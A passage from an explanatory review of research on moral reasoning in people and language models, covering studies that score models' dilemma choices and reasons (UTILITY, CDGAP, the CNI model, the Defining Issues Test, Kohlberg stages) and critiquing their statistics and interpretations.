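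In *Selfish Incentive, Moral Choice, and Moral Justification*, a thesis written under Krebs's guidance, Carpendale (1990) tested these views on 40 male students. Each student had a defective article to sell and decided how much to tell the buyer, a supposed partner in the study, about its faults. He could charge $2 if he disclosed everything and $20 if he disclosed nothing. Half of the students kept the money, while the others made a hypothetical decision. All then justified both disclosing and concealing the faults, and answered two of Kohlberg's dilemmas.

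On Kohlberg's scale from 100 to 500, the reasons for disclosing averaged 279, near Stage 3, and many students appealed to the golden rule. The reasons for concealing averaged 204, near Stage 2, and a typical one was that the seller was just trying to survive. The option a student was defending thus made a difference of three-quarters of a stage. On Kohlberg's own dilemmas the same students averaged 342, and every one of them scored lower on the sale dilemma. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a person has a single stage.

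A student's score on Kohlberg's dilemmas was almost unrelated to how much he disclosed (r = 0.08). This is only weak evidence that the scores are useless, because nearly all the students scored between Stages 3 and 4. With only 40 people, the result is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.38.

The reasons students gave for disclosing in the sale itself were more closely related to their choices. Students who disclosed more gave higher-stage reasons (r = 0.44). But they gave these reasons after choosing, and may have argued better for what they had just done. Carpendale could not tell whether the reasons shaped the choice or followed from it. Students who charged more also put more of the responsibility for finding faults on the buyer (r = 0.61), which looks like an excuse, though some may have believed this before the sale.

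Real money had the opposite effect from what Carpendale predicted. Students who kept the proceeds charged $8.50 on average, while those deciding hypothetically charged $11.95. He suggests that real stakes made students more aware of the buyer, but he proposed this only after seeing the result. Hypothetical answers can evidently make people look less honest than they are when someone else could really lose money.

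### How well reasoning scores predict conduct

Most research on moral reasoning and behaviour has found some connection. According to Carpendale, a 1980 review by Augusto Blasi found that in most studies, people with higher scores on Kohlberg's test tended to behave more morally. Rest and colleagues cite a review in which DIT scores had a statistically significant relationship with 32 of 47 measures of helpful behaviour and professional decision-making. If there were no relationship, about two of the 47 would be significant by chance.

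The number of significant results doesn't show how strong the relationship is, since even a very weak correlation becomes significant in a large enough sample. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give a better idea of the strength to expect, although the ones below measured other moral traits. The meta-analysis *Moral disengagement and crime in adult prison population* found a correlation of 0.26 between crime and moral disengagement, which is the tendency to excuse one's own harmful acts, for example by blaming the victim. Each measure therefore accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other (0.26 squared). Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, found that how central being moral is to people's sense of who they are helps to predict their conduct, but no better than other psychological measures do.

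DIT scores are more closely related to people's opinions than to their behaviour. Rest and colleagues report typical correlations of 0.40 to 0.65 with political attitudes, so the scores account for 16% to 42% of the variation in those attitudes. A test of moral reasoning can therefore be quite informative about what someone thinks of abortion or free speech, but much less informative about how they will act.

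By this standard, a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 between a language model's test score and its later behaviour would be unremarkable. It would also be easy to miss in a small sample. A correlation of 0.26 is statistically significant only with a sample of nearly 60 or more. Jung and colleagues, who compared models' questionnaire scores with their advice, had 17 models, so only a correlation of about 0.48 or more would have been significant.

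## Are models consequentialist by their choices and deontological by their reasons?

Samway and colleagues scored both the choices and the written reasons of the same models. Taken at face value, the scores make several models consequentialist in their choices and deontological in their reasons. But the two scores are based on partly different dilemmas, and deontologists can also favour saving more people, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks.

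### How the two scores work

The 640 self-driving-car dilemmas vary the age, gender, social status and fitness of the people at risk, and the number in each group, from one to five. The models date from 2023 to April 2025 and include versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek.

The choice score, UTILITY, uses only dilemmas in which the groups differ in size. It is the number of extra lives a model saves, divided by the number it could have saved. Suppose a model faces one person against two, and then one person against five. If it saves the one person in the first case and the five in the second, it has saved four of the five possible extra lives, so its UTILITY is 0.8. A model that always saves the larger group scores 1.

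The reason score, CDGAP, works like the one in the invented example: the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones. It covers all the dilemmas, including those with equal groups. The judge model picks reasons from this list:

| Consequentialist reasons | Deontological reasons |
|---|---|
| Save the greatest number | Treat everyone as morally equal |
| Save those with longest to live | Choose at random |
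| Save those who may contribute most in future | Save the more vulnerable |
| Save those who have contributed most in the past | Save the disadvantaged |
| Save those with the most dependants | Follow the law |
| Save the strong, who are likelier to survive | Save the innocent before wrongdoers |
| Save the weaker, so that everyone may survive | Consider the well-being of animals |
| Save those who could inspire others | Put humans before animals |

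If a response contains several reasons, the judge lists them in order of relevance. The first has a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. If the judge lists equality first and the number of lives second, the response scores (0.5 − 1)/1.5, or about −0.33.

### Reasoning first moves the scores in opposite directions

Samway and colleagues calculated both scores for reasoning before the decision and for explanation after it. These are the averages across models:

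| Dilemmas | UTILITY, decision first | UTILITY, reasoning first | CDGAP, decision first | CDGAP, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.641 | 0.792 | 0.230 | 0.052 |
| Age | 0.610 | 0.783 | 0.576 | 0.364 |
| Gender | 0.672 | 0.820 | −0.003 | −0.143 |
| Social status | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.103 | −0.042 |
| Fitness | 0.648 | 0.795 | 0.243 | 0.028 |

When the models reasoned first, they saved more people but gave fewer consequentialist reasons. The same reversal appears in all four kinds of dilemma.

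When models reason first, the average CDGAP is still slightly above zero, with about 53% consequentialist reasons and 47% deontological ones. The paper's abstract describes this reasoning as tending to favour deontological principles, which fits the direction of the change better than the average. Only the gender and social-status dilemmas average on the deontological side. Samway and colleagues suggest that people usually discuss age in terms of life expectancy and gender in terms of fairness, and that the models' reasons follow the same pattern.

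They also suggest that models which decide first may rely on associations learned in training and then defend their answer by its outcomes, but they did not test this.

Part of the rise in UTILITY may have nothing to do with moral outlook. A model that always picked option A would save the larger group half the time and score 0.5. Samway and colleagues found that models whose choices stayed the same when the options were swapped also tended to have high UTILITY. If a model chooses by the order of the options in a fraction p of the dilemmas and saves the larger group in the rest, its UTILITY is 1 − p/2. A rise from 0.641 to 0.792 would then mean p had fallen from 0.72 to 0.42. Real models are unlikely to be this simple, but the calculation shows that UTILITY can rise just because a model answers more consistently.

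### Preference training and reasoning models

Samway and colleagues also compared four models before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a post-training method that uses pairs of responses. UTILITY rose in all four, while CDGAP fell in the three larger ones.

This can change a model's category, as it did for OLMo 2 13B. Its UTILITY rose from 0.59 to 0.65, meaning its choices moved further towards saving the larger group, while its CDGAP fell from 0.04 to −0.10, which moved its reasons to the deontological side. In Tülu 3 70B, UTILITY rose from 0.80 to 0.88 and CDGAP fell from −0.07 to −0.12. In the smallest model, Instella 3B, both scores rose, UTILITY from 0.50 to 0.62 and CDGAP from 0.26 to 0.33. Four models provide only weak evidence of a difference between large and small ones.

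Samway and colleagues got a different result when they paired six reasoning models with the most similar conventional models, which they prompted to reason before answering.

| Conventional model → reasoning model | UTILITY | CDGAP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B → QwQ 32B | 0.77 → 0.93 | −0.09 → 0.18 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning mode off → on | 0.92 → 0.94 | −0.04 → 0.13 |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning mode off → on | 0.95 → 1.00 | −0.23 → −0.01 |
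| Llama 3.1 8B → R1 Llama 8B | 0.58 → 0.87 | −0.08 → 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B → R1 Llama 70B | 0.74 → 0.99 | −0.12 → −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.09 → 0.05 |

Five of the six conventional models have a UTILITY above 0.5 and a CDGAP below zero, so the two scores put them in different categories. Qwen 3 32B without its reasoning mode is the clearest example, since it nearly always saves the larger group but gives mostly deontological reasons.

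UTILITY is higher for the reasoning model in all six pairs, and CDGAP is higher in five. Both differences are only just statistically significant. The two Qwen 3 pairs are the cleanest comparisons because each uses a single model with its reasoning mode off or on. In both pairs, both scores are higher with reasoning on. Deliberating before a decision therefore doesn't always make a model's reasons more deontological. The effect seems to depend on whether the deliberation comes from a prompt or from specialised training.

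### Do the two scores really conflict?

UTILITY excludes dilemmas with equal groups, but CDGAP includes them, and they lower it. Samway and colleagues found that every model's reasons were more deontological when the groups were equal than when they were unequal. This is to be expected, since nobody can appeal to the number of lives when the numbers are the same. Suppose a model has a CDGAP of +0.4 for unequal groups and −0.6 for equal ones, with the same number of dilemmas of each kind. Its overall CDGAP is −0.1, which looks deontological. But in the unequal dilemmas, the only ones UTILITY counts, its reasons are consequentialist and agree with its choices.

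Samway and colleagues plotted CDGAP separately for dilemmas with unequal groups, but the averages that show the reversal combine dilemmas with equal and unequal groups. The separate plots give some reason to expect that choices and reasons would agree more closely if both were measured on the same kind of dilemma. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test had higher UTILITY. They also gave more consequentialist reasons in dilemmas with unequal groups, and their reasons became more deontological only in dilemmas with equal groups.

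The mix of dilemmas can't explain the reversal, because the models faced the same dilemmas whether they reasoned before or after choosing. But the fall in CDGAP might come mostly from dilemmas with equal groups. In one of the paper's sample responses, the model chooses between a man and a woman. It first reasons that there is no moral basis for preferring either, then picks the man at random, and the judge records two deontological reasons. A model that has already picked the man has to defend that choice, and may cite a benefit of saving him. This difference would lower CDGAP when models reason first, even if their reasons in the unequal dilemmas stayed the same.

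Some of the labels are also debatable. Random choice counts as deontological, but a consequentialist who expects equal outcomes has no objection to it. Rewarding people for past contributions counts as consequentialist, although it is based on what they deserve rather than on an outcome. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some reasons could belong to either theory.

The choices are ambiguous too, and a high UTILITY is therefore weak evidence of consequentialism. Unlike Frank when he pushes the man off the footbridge, the car doesn't use anyone's body to save the others, so few deontological rules would forbid saving the larger group.

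The individual reasons support this reading. Models that appealed more often to the number of lives tended to have higher UTILITY, but so did models that appealed more often to equality, even though appeals to equality lower CDGAP. Across models, UTILITY and CDGAP were not strongly correlated. Reasons written before the decision generally correlated much more strongly with UTILITY than those written afterwards. These correlations compare whole models, so they don't show that a particular reason led to a particular choice.

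When the dilemmas are more varied, no single label fits the choices or the reasons very well. Hota and Jokinen (*Conscience conflict?*, 2025) gave five open models six dilemmas, sampled ten responses to each, and classified the written reasons by hand. In one dilemma, an engineer can stop a bridge from collapsing by cutting power to a hospital, which would probably save more than 50 people but endanger three to five patients. The models converged on saving the bridge and on utilitarian reasons. In another, a manager has to decide whom to promote, and reasons based on virtues of character dominated, particularly in Mistral and Phi4. Only one person coded the reasons, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but no model kept to one outlook throughout. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result from answers alone, with ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet alternating between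 utilitarian and deontological choices across 12 scenarios.

### Helping strangers and harming people

Researchers can also categorize a model more precisely without reading its justifications, for example by measuring the two parts of utilitarianism separately, as the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale does. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2024) gave the scale's nine statements to 15 models from 2023 and early 2024.

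The researchers wrote six versions of the instructions, some with numbers and some with words, and reversed the order of the scale in half of them. If a model favours high numbers or the first option, this bias should largely cancel out in the average. Each model answered every version ten times, which gave 540 responses. They discarded an average if the model's answers varied too much, for example between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" on the same statement. This removed five of the 30 averages.

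Marraffini and colleagues compared the remaining models with 282 people, who averaged 3.65 out of 7 for impartial beneficence and 3.31 for instrumental harm. Ten models scored significantly higher than the people on beneficence, and nine scored significantly lower on harm. They conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm, a combination that matches neither the public's views nor any of the moral theories they considered.

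Each half of that conclusion holds for most of the models, but only five of the 15 differ significantly from people in both ways. They are GPT-3.5, Gemma 1.1 7B, Gemini Pro 1.0, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B. Some of the larger models show another pattern:

| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
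| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus lean against both parts of utilitarianism. Model size seems to matter, though developers often keep it secret.

To check that the results did not depend on nine familiar statements, Marraffini and colleagues used GPT-4 to draft new ones and had three experts on utilitarianism review them. Nine models answered the final 90 statements, and no average differed from the original result by more than 0.8.

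These scores help explain how a model can save the larger group in a car dilemma without being consistently utilitarian. Gemini Pro 1.0 strongly rejects harming someone as a means to a greater good, but that view does not require a car to hit five people instead of one.

### Changing the consequences

Researchers can also learn more from answers by changing the likely outcomes of a dilemma and seeing whether the model's choice changes. In *Right vs. Right* (2024), after a model had chosen an action, the researchers added bad consequences for that action and good ones for the alternative. Larger and more advanced models generally changed their choices less, so the researchers called them more inclined towards deontology. UTILITY suggests the opposite trend, because more capable models save the larger group more often. Two measures based only on answers can therefore disagree about which models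 are more consequentialist.

Later results are mixed. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) includes a scenario about banning a controversial user from a social media platform. Spelling out the consequences changed people's preferences moderately but completely reversed those of some larger closed models. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, models made the same decision with and without a description of the consequences in 73% to 97% of dilemmas, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 84%.

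A model may keep to its choice for reasons other than duty. The original text may already have made the consequences clear, or the model may tend to recommend doing nothing whatever the situation. Researchers have to vary more than the outcome to tell these explanations apart.

### The CNI model

Psychologists developed a statistical model called the CNI model to separate three influences on moral choices: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Gawronski and Ng (2024) explain in *Beyond Trolleyology* that ordinary trolley problems do not separate these influences. Someone who pushes a man off a footbridge to save five people may care a great deal about the five or unusually little about harming the one. Someone who refuses may be following a rule against killing or may prefer not to act.

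The CNI model needs four versions of each dilemma. A norm forbids the action in two versions and requires it in the other two. Within each pair, the action does more good than harm in one version but not in the other. In one dilemma, the respondent runs a hospital where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus.

In the model, each response results from up to three steps. With probability C, the respondent follows the consequences. If not, they follow the norm with probability N. If they follow neither, they choose inaction with probability I. The probability of acting for neither reason is r = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). The last column of the table uses C = 0.2, N = 0.5 and I = 0.8, so r = 0.08.

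| Proposed action | Norm | Benefits outweigh costs? | Probability of acting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the student a medicine that will kill her but stop a deadly virus | Forbids it | Yes | C + r | 0.28 |
| Give her the same medicine to stop a virus that causes stomach cramps | Forbids it | No | r | 0.08 |
| Send her home for life-saving treatment, which may spread a virus that causes cramps | Requires it | Yes | C + (1 − C)N + r | 0.68 |
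| Send her home for life-saving treatment, which may spread a deadly virus | Requires it | No | (1 − C)N + r | 0.48 |

A trolley problem corresponds only to the first row. A respondent with C = 0, N = 0 and I = 0.72 would also act 28% of the time in that row, despite ignoring both consequences and norms. Researchers need the other three rows to tell the difference, so they find the values of C, N and I that best fit all four observed rates.

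In Gawronski and Ng's review, people's C and N scores were fairly stable over a month, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.84, but their I scores were much less stable, at 0.41. Critics of the method also point out that, because of the order of its steps, N describes only the responses that consequences have not already settled, and I describes only those that neither consequences nor norms have settled. *Resolving the Limitations of the CNI Model in Moral Decision Making* instead recommends the CAN algorithm, which measures the preference for action across all the dilemmas.

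### What the CNI model finds in language models

In *What Counts Underlying LLMs' Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, Wu and Deng (2025) gave three open models four versions of each of 12 scenarios and asked whether they accepted the action. The percentages are the shares of responses that accepted it when the prompt did not mention observers.

| | Qwen 1.5 14B | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
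| Forbidden, benefits greater | 0% | 9% | 67% |
| Forbidden, costs greater | 0% | 8% | 58% |
| Required, benefits greater | 42% | 75% | 75% |
| Required, costs greater | 58% | 58% | 92% |
| C (consequences) | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| N (norms) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| I (inaction) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.21 |

DeepSeek-R1 scores high on the first row, which resembles a trolley problem, because it tends to accept action in general. That score makes it look consequentialist, but its estimated sensitivity to consequences is zero, and it accepted forbidden actions almost as often when they did more harm than good. Qwen looks deontological on the same row because it refused every forbidden action. It does respond to norms, but its refusals also reflect a preference for inaction.

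This doesn't prove that the models ignore consequences. Wu and Deng repeated each question ten times at a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so the repeats add little information. Most of the rates are exact twelfths, as they would be if a model gave the same answer every time. DeepSeek-R1's 67% and 58% then differ by one scenario, eight out of 12 versus seven. Wu and Deng also seem to have swapped the confidence intervals for Qwen's N and I, although the estimates fit its answers.

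The models' preference for inaction may partly be a preference for the word "no". In these dilemmas, "yes" always means acting and "no" always means not acting. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports on a study in which language models favoured inaction and also said "no" more often than "yes". The CNI model would count both tendencies under I, its inaction parameter. Researchers can separate them by asking about the same decision in opposite ways. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses paired questions that differ only in whether they ask the model to approve or oppose an action.

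Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, used CNI dilemmas to investigate what caused a shift in models' answers. They tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, alone and in groups of two or three copies that discussed each dilemma. All six became more willing in groups to accept direct harm to one person for the benefit of others. If we scored only the answers, we would classify this as the same utilitarian shift in every model.

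On the CNI dilemmas, GPT-4.1 seemed to become more accepting only where the best outcome required breaking a norm, while Llama 3.3 also seemed to become more favourable to some choices with worse outcomes. These patterns are less certain than the overall shift because Keshmirian and colleagues compared average ratings for each type of dilemma and did not report values of C, N and I. They also describe a negative coefficient as an increase for QwQ but a positive one as an increase for GPT-4.1.

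Research on people offers a parallel to the effect of reasoning first. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) reports three experiments in which some participants thought about reasons before judging CNI dilemmas, while others relied on intuition. Thinking about reasons increased N but had no consistent effect on C or I. In the first experiment, a traditional score calculated from the trolley-like dilemmas alone did not differ significantly between the groups.

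Reasoning before answering likewise made the models that Samway and colleagues tested talk more about duties and equality, but it also made them save more people. UTILITY can't show whether norms had gained influence over their choices, because saving the larger group broke no obvious norm. Researchers could test this by giving models the CNI dilemmas in both orders, reasoning first and answering first, and comparing the values of N.

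## Do models reason at a higher moral stage than their choices suggest?

Researchers can score a choice as more or less consequentialist because consequentialism recommends one option over the other. Kohlberg's theory of moral stages classifies reasons rather than choices, so two people at the same stage can defend opposite verdicts. Anyone who reports that a model's reasons are at a higher stage than its choices therefore needs a way to assign stages to choices.

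### Early results from the Defining Issues Test

The studies of 2023 and 2024 mostly avoided this problem by using the Defining Issues Test (DIT), whose P-score depends only on how a respondent ranks supplied reasons. Tanmay and colleagues gave it to seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They used five of the six original dilemmas, dropping the one about giving a suffering patient an overdose of painkiller because most of the models did not answer it. They also wrote four new dilemmas, partly so that these could not have been in the models' training data.

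A random ranking would average 30.56, because three of the nine dilemmas have three post-conventional statements instead of four. GPT-3 averaged 29.84 and often ranked the first, third, fifth and seventh statements highest, whatever their content. GPT-4 averaged 55.68. Surveys of people have found averages of about 20 for junior high-school pupils, 30 for senior high-school pupils, 40 to 46 for college students and other adults, and 53 to 63 for graduate students. Tanmay and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was at the level of a graduate student and the other models, except GPT-3, at the level of an average adult.

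That conclusion depends on which dilemmas go into the average. Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, list the scores of three of these models on each dilemma. Averaging the original and the new dilemmas separately gives these results in English:

| | Five original dilemmas | Four new dilemmas | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
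| ChatGPT | 39.6 | 58.7 | 48.1 |
| Llama2-Chat 70B | 38.4 | 62.0 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 55.7 |
| Random ranking | 28.3 | 33.3 | 30.6 |

The human averages come from the original test. ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat score just below the adult range on its dilemmas, but their scores on the new dilemmas would place them at the level of graduate students. Only GPT-4 falls into the same category on both sets.

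The models' decisions did not follow their P-scores. One dilemma is whether to hire a minority candidate when the local community is prejudiced. Every model consistently favoured the same decision, yet ChatGPT scored 22, Llama2-Chat 28 and GPT-4 40, against a random baseline of 33. In the other eight dilemmas, the July 2023 version of ChatGPT did not clearly favour any decision, but it still had the P-score of a typical adult.

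Khandelwal and colleagues also translated the dilemmas into five other languages. GPT-4's decisions differed more between English and Russian than between English and any of the other languages, but its average P-scores were similar, at 55.68 in English and 53.27 in Russian. These averages hide large changes in its rankings, so they don't show that its reasoning stayed the same while its decisions changed. On Heinz's dilemma, GPT-4 scored 64 in English and 38 in Russian, but higher Russian scores on some other dilemmas offset much of that gap.

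In a small experiment with ChatGPT, a decision and the reasons for it changed together. In *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education*, Han (2023) gave ChatGPT a short version of the DIT with three dilemmas and 24 questions. Each question offered one post-conventional consideration and two others. ChatGPT chose the post-conventional one 11 times, and its score of 45.83 put it at the 40th percentile of 1,596 undergraduates. Someone picking at random would score at least as high about 14% of the time.

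Han then asked for reasons in free text. In a dilemma about an escaped prisoner who has since led an exemplary life, ChatGPT recommended reporting him to the police, citing the law and accountability. Han had it read Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, which defends civil disobedience, and asked again. This time it recommended not reporting him, citing rehabilitation and mercy. Han reports only one such conversation and told ChatGPT to take the letter's lessons into account, so the experiment can't establish that the new reasons produced the new decision, only that a prompt can change both at once.

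### Thirteen models and six dilemmas

The DIT supplies the reasons, so a high score may mean only that a model recognises sophisticated reasons. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, by Kasat, Singh and colleagues, instead assigns stages to reasons that models write themselves. The 13 models include Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and several versions of Qwen3. The six dilemmas are about Heinz's theft, a runaway trolley, a lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise.

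The researchers presented each dilemma in three ways: they asked for a response directly, told the model to reason step by step, or told it to answer as a moral philosopher. With three responses to each prompt, the design gives a total of 13 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 702. A judge model assigned each response to a stage.

| Stage | Models' responses | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
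| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 make up 86% of the models' responses but 20% of the human reference. Larger models tended to score higher, but model averages ranged only from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. Ministral 8B, the smallest model, averaged 5.17. The average was 5.20 with direct questions, 5.48 with step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 with the moral philosopher prompt, but these differences were not statistically significant.

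Kasat and colleagues then measured the association between the models' reasons and choices with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two classifications are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. It was 0.61, so reasons and choices mostly went together. But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers considered more typical of Stage 3 or 4. The researchers call this "moral decoupling" and regard it as a failure of logic.

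Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. In the table above, 10% of responses are at Stage 4, but according to one caption, only Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o gave any such responses, at a rate of about 11%, which would make Stage 4 less than 2% of the total. The table's percentages also imply an average stage of 5.12, whereas the mean of the 13 models' averages is 5.38. The measure of how far the models' distributions diverge from the human one ranges from 0.20 to 0.76 in one caption, but is above 0.60 for every model in another. On any of these numbers, the great majority of responses are at Stages 5 and 6, but the exact share is uncertain.

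The human reference is less well supported. Kasat and colleagues attribute it partly to the Moral Machine experiment, which recorded whom people would spare but did not sort their reasons into stages. They also cite the wider literature on moral development, and Stages 5 and 6 are rare in interviews. But the 1987 scoring manual has no separate Stage 6, so no one using it could have placed 5% of people or 31% of a model's responses there. The judge applied a looser version of Kohlberg's scheme than human coders do, so comparing the two columns directly is risky.

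### Can a choice have a stage?

In their charts, Kasat and colleagues divide choices into those that break a rule and those that follow one. They call the rule-breaking choices "principled" and expect them to come with post-conventional reasons. A Stage 5 reason for following a rule counts as a mismatch only under this assumption. Kohlberg's scoring manual offers little support for the assumption, since it gives examples of reasons at every stage for both options.

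Part of the case on the other side comes from Kohlberg. In later work with Daniel Candee, he argued that people at the highest stages tend to make the same choice in certain dilemmas. Carpendale describes Kohlberg's approach as assuming that a person's stage leads to their choice. Nisan and Koriat cite several studies in which people at higher and lower stages made different moral decisions, but they also report that researchers disagreed about why. Some thought the decisions depended on the reasoning. Others took the results as a sign that Kohlberg had not really separated how people reason from what they favour.

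If Kohlberg's later view is right, a choice can be evidence of a stage, but only in dilemmas where people at high stages converge on the same option. Researchers would have to establish that option separately for each dilemma. In Heinz's case it is probably stealing the drug, which the top-stage response recommends in Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Adolescent Development*. It is much harder to see why breaking a promise should be the principled option. As Tanmay and colleagues explain, one form of Stage 5 reasoning bases obligations on voluntary commitments, and a promise is the most familiar example of one.

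Post-conventional thinkers can also follow rules for post-conventional reasons. Rest and colleagues describe a shift from supporting all established practices to supporting those that serve a community's shared ideals. By their definition, nearly all modern moral philosophers are post-conventional, from the liberal John Rawls to the libertarian Robert Nozick. These philosophers disagree about much, so we often can't predict what someone would choose just from knowing that they are post-conventional.

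Kasat and colleagues point out that the models' choices depended mainly on the dilemma. Nearly all the responses favoured breaking the rule in the dilemmas about the trolley, the stolen food and the promise, and following it in the doctor's dilemma. If the doctor's rule is to tell patients the truth, a response could defend following it by appealing to the patient's right to know. That Stage 5 reason supports the choice, but on this coding the response would look decoupled.

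Differences between the dilemmas could also have produced some of the overall association between reasons and choices. Suppose there are two dilemmas and every reason is at Stage 5 or Stage 6. In the first, every response breaks the rule and 80% of the reasons are at Stage 6. In the second, every response follows the rule and 20% of the reasons are at Stage 6. The choice never varies within a dilemma, so it can't be related to the stage of the reasons there. Yet if we combine equal numbers of responses to both dilemmas, Cramér's V is 0.60. The six real dilemmas differed much less in stage than these two, so this effect probably explains only part of the 0.61. Researchers could remove it by calculating the association separately for each dilemma.

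Choices are even less informative when every model makes the same one. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, pressed eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to decide whether Heinz's theft was justified. All eight said it was. GPT-5 put life above property, Claude appealed to the right to life, and Grok 4 cited urgent need and the failure of institutions. The researchers attribute much of this agreement to the story, in which the druggist charges an extreme price and Heinz has run out of lawful options. They suggest varying the drug's chance of success, the druggist's motives and whether the theft would harm other patients.

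Kasat and colleagues would have a stronger case that models are incoherent if they checked whether each written argument supports the option the model chose. A response that argues for telling a patient the truth and then recommends lying contradicts itself, whatever the stage of its argument. They propose a similar test for future work, using pairs of dilemmas in which high-stage language supports one action and sound reasoning supports the other.

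### Do models give the same response to every dilemma?

Kasat and colleagues also describe the models' responses to different dilemmas as "logically indistinguishable". Their evidence is an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) above 0.90, which they take to mean that models hardly adapt their reasoning to the problem. The version of the ICC that they describe treats the models as the things being measured and the dilemmas as the raters. Its formula is:

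ICC = (B − E) / (B + (k − 1)E)

Here k is the number of dilemmas, B reflects how much the models differ on average, and E reflects how much those differences change from one dilemma to the next.

Suppose one model scores Stage 4 on the first of two dilemmas and Stage 5 on the second, while another scores Stage 5 and then Stage 6. The gap between the models is one stage both times, so E is 0 and the ICC is 1, its highest possible value, even though both models moved up a stage between dilemmas. If every model instead scored Stage 5 on every dilemma, B and E would both be 0 and the ICC would be undefined. A high ICC of this kind therefore means the models keep their positions relative to one another. It doesn't measure whether any model's responses stay the same.

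This ICC also describes a whole group of models, but Kasat and colleagues report a separate value for each model. They put all 13 values above 0.90, but in another caption they call the value for DeepSeek V3.1 "notably low".

The average stage for each dilemma is better evidence of uniformity, since it ranged only from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley. By comparison, Carpendale's students scored more than half a stage lower when they explained how they would sell a faulty article than on Kohlberg's dilemmas. The models' stages may be less sensitive to the situation than people's, but none of the six dilemmas puts the respondent's own profit at stake, as that sale did. Two Stage 5 responses can also contain different arguments and reach opposite conclusions. The models' choices changed sharply between the doctor's dilemma and the others, which is hard to reconcile with the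 claim that their responses were indistinguishable.

### The moral ventriloquism hypothesis

Kasat and colleagues explain their results with a hypothesis they call "moral ventriloquism". In post-training, developers reward responses that people or other models rate as ethical, and those responses often mention rights, universal principles and avoiding harm. So a model could learn the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads people to use it.

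Neuman and colleagues described Kohlberg's six stages to eight models and asked what percentage of their own difficult moral decisions belonged to each. The models assigned most of their decisions to Stages 5 and 6, but spread human reasoning more widely across the stages. Neuman and colleagues interpret this as a finding about the models' rhetoric, not as evidence of superior moral development, because a model has no childhood in which to pass through the stages.

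It is harder to show that no moral reasoning lies behind the models' language. Kasat and colleagues argue that if models had developed moral reasoning, their stages would resemble those of human adults, with Stage 4 the most common. But the high scores are consistent with real reasoning as well as imitation, because a system that reasoned unusually well about ethics might score above the average adult, as many philosophers presumably would. And if most responses had been at Stage 4, a sceptic could have said that the models were imitating ordinary people.

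The comparison of training methods is also inconclusive, since the type of training had no significant effect on stage overall (p = 0.065). As a partial control, Kasat and colleagues point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that they believe received much less training on moral responses. They report that it used a sparser moral vocabulary and had a lower average stage. The vocabulary result supports their view, but the model's average stage was 5.33, higher than that of Qwen3-32B (5.00), a general-purpose model of about the same size, and equal to that of DeepSeek R1. This suggests that training can change a model's moral vocabulary without changing its stage.

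A better test would compare the same models before and after post-training, as Samway and colleagues did for consequentialist and deontological reasons. If the share of Stage 5 and 6 responses rose sharply, post-training would be the likely source of that language. The comparison still would not show whether the reasons influenced the choices.

Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may be circular. Post-training rewards much the same ideas that define the highest stages, so a model could score high for that reason alone. The judge models have been through similar training and may favour the same language. The researchers also distinguish their observation that models produce post-conventional language from their interpretation that no genuine moral reasoning lies behind it. They accept that confirming the interpretation would take evidence from inside the models.

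### What a stage label can mean

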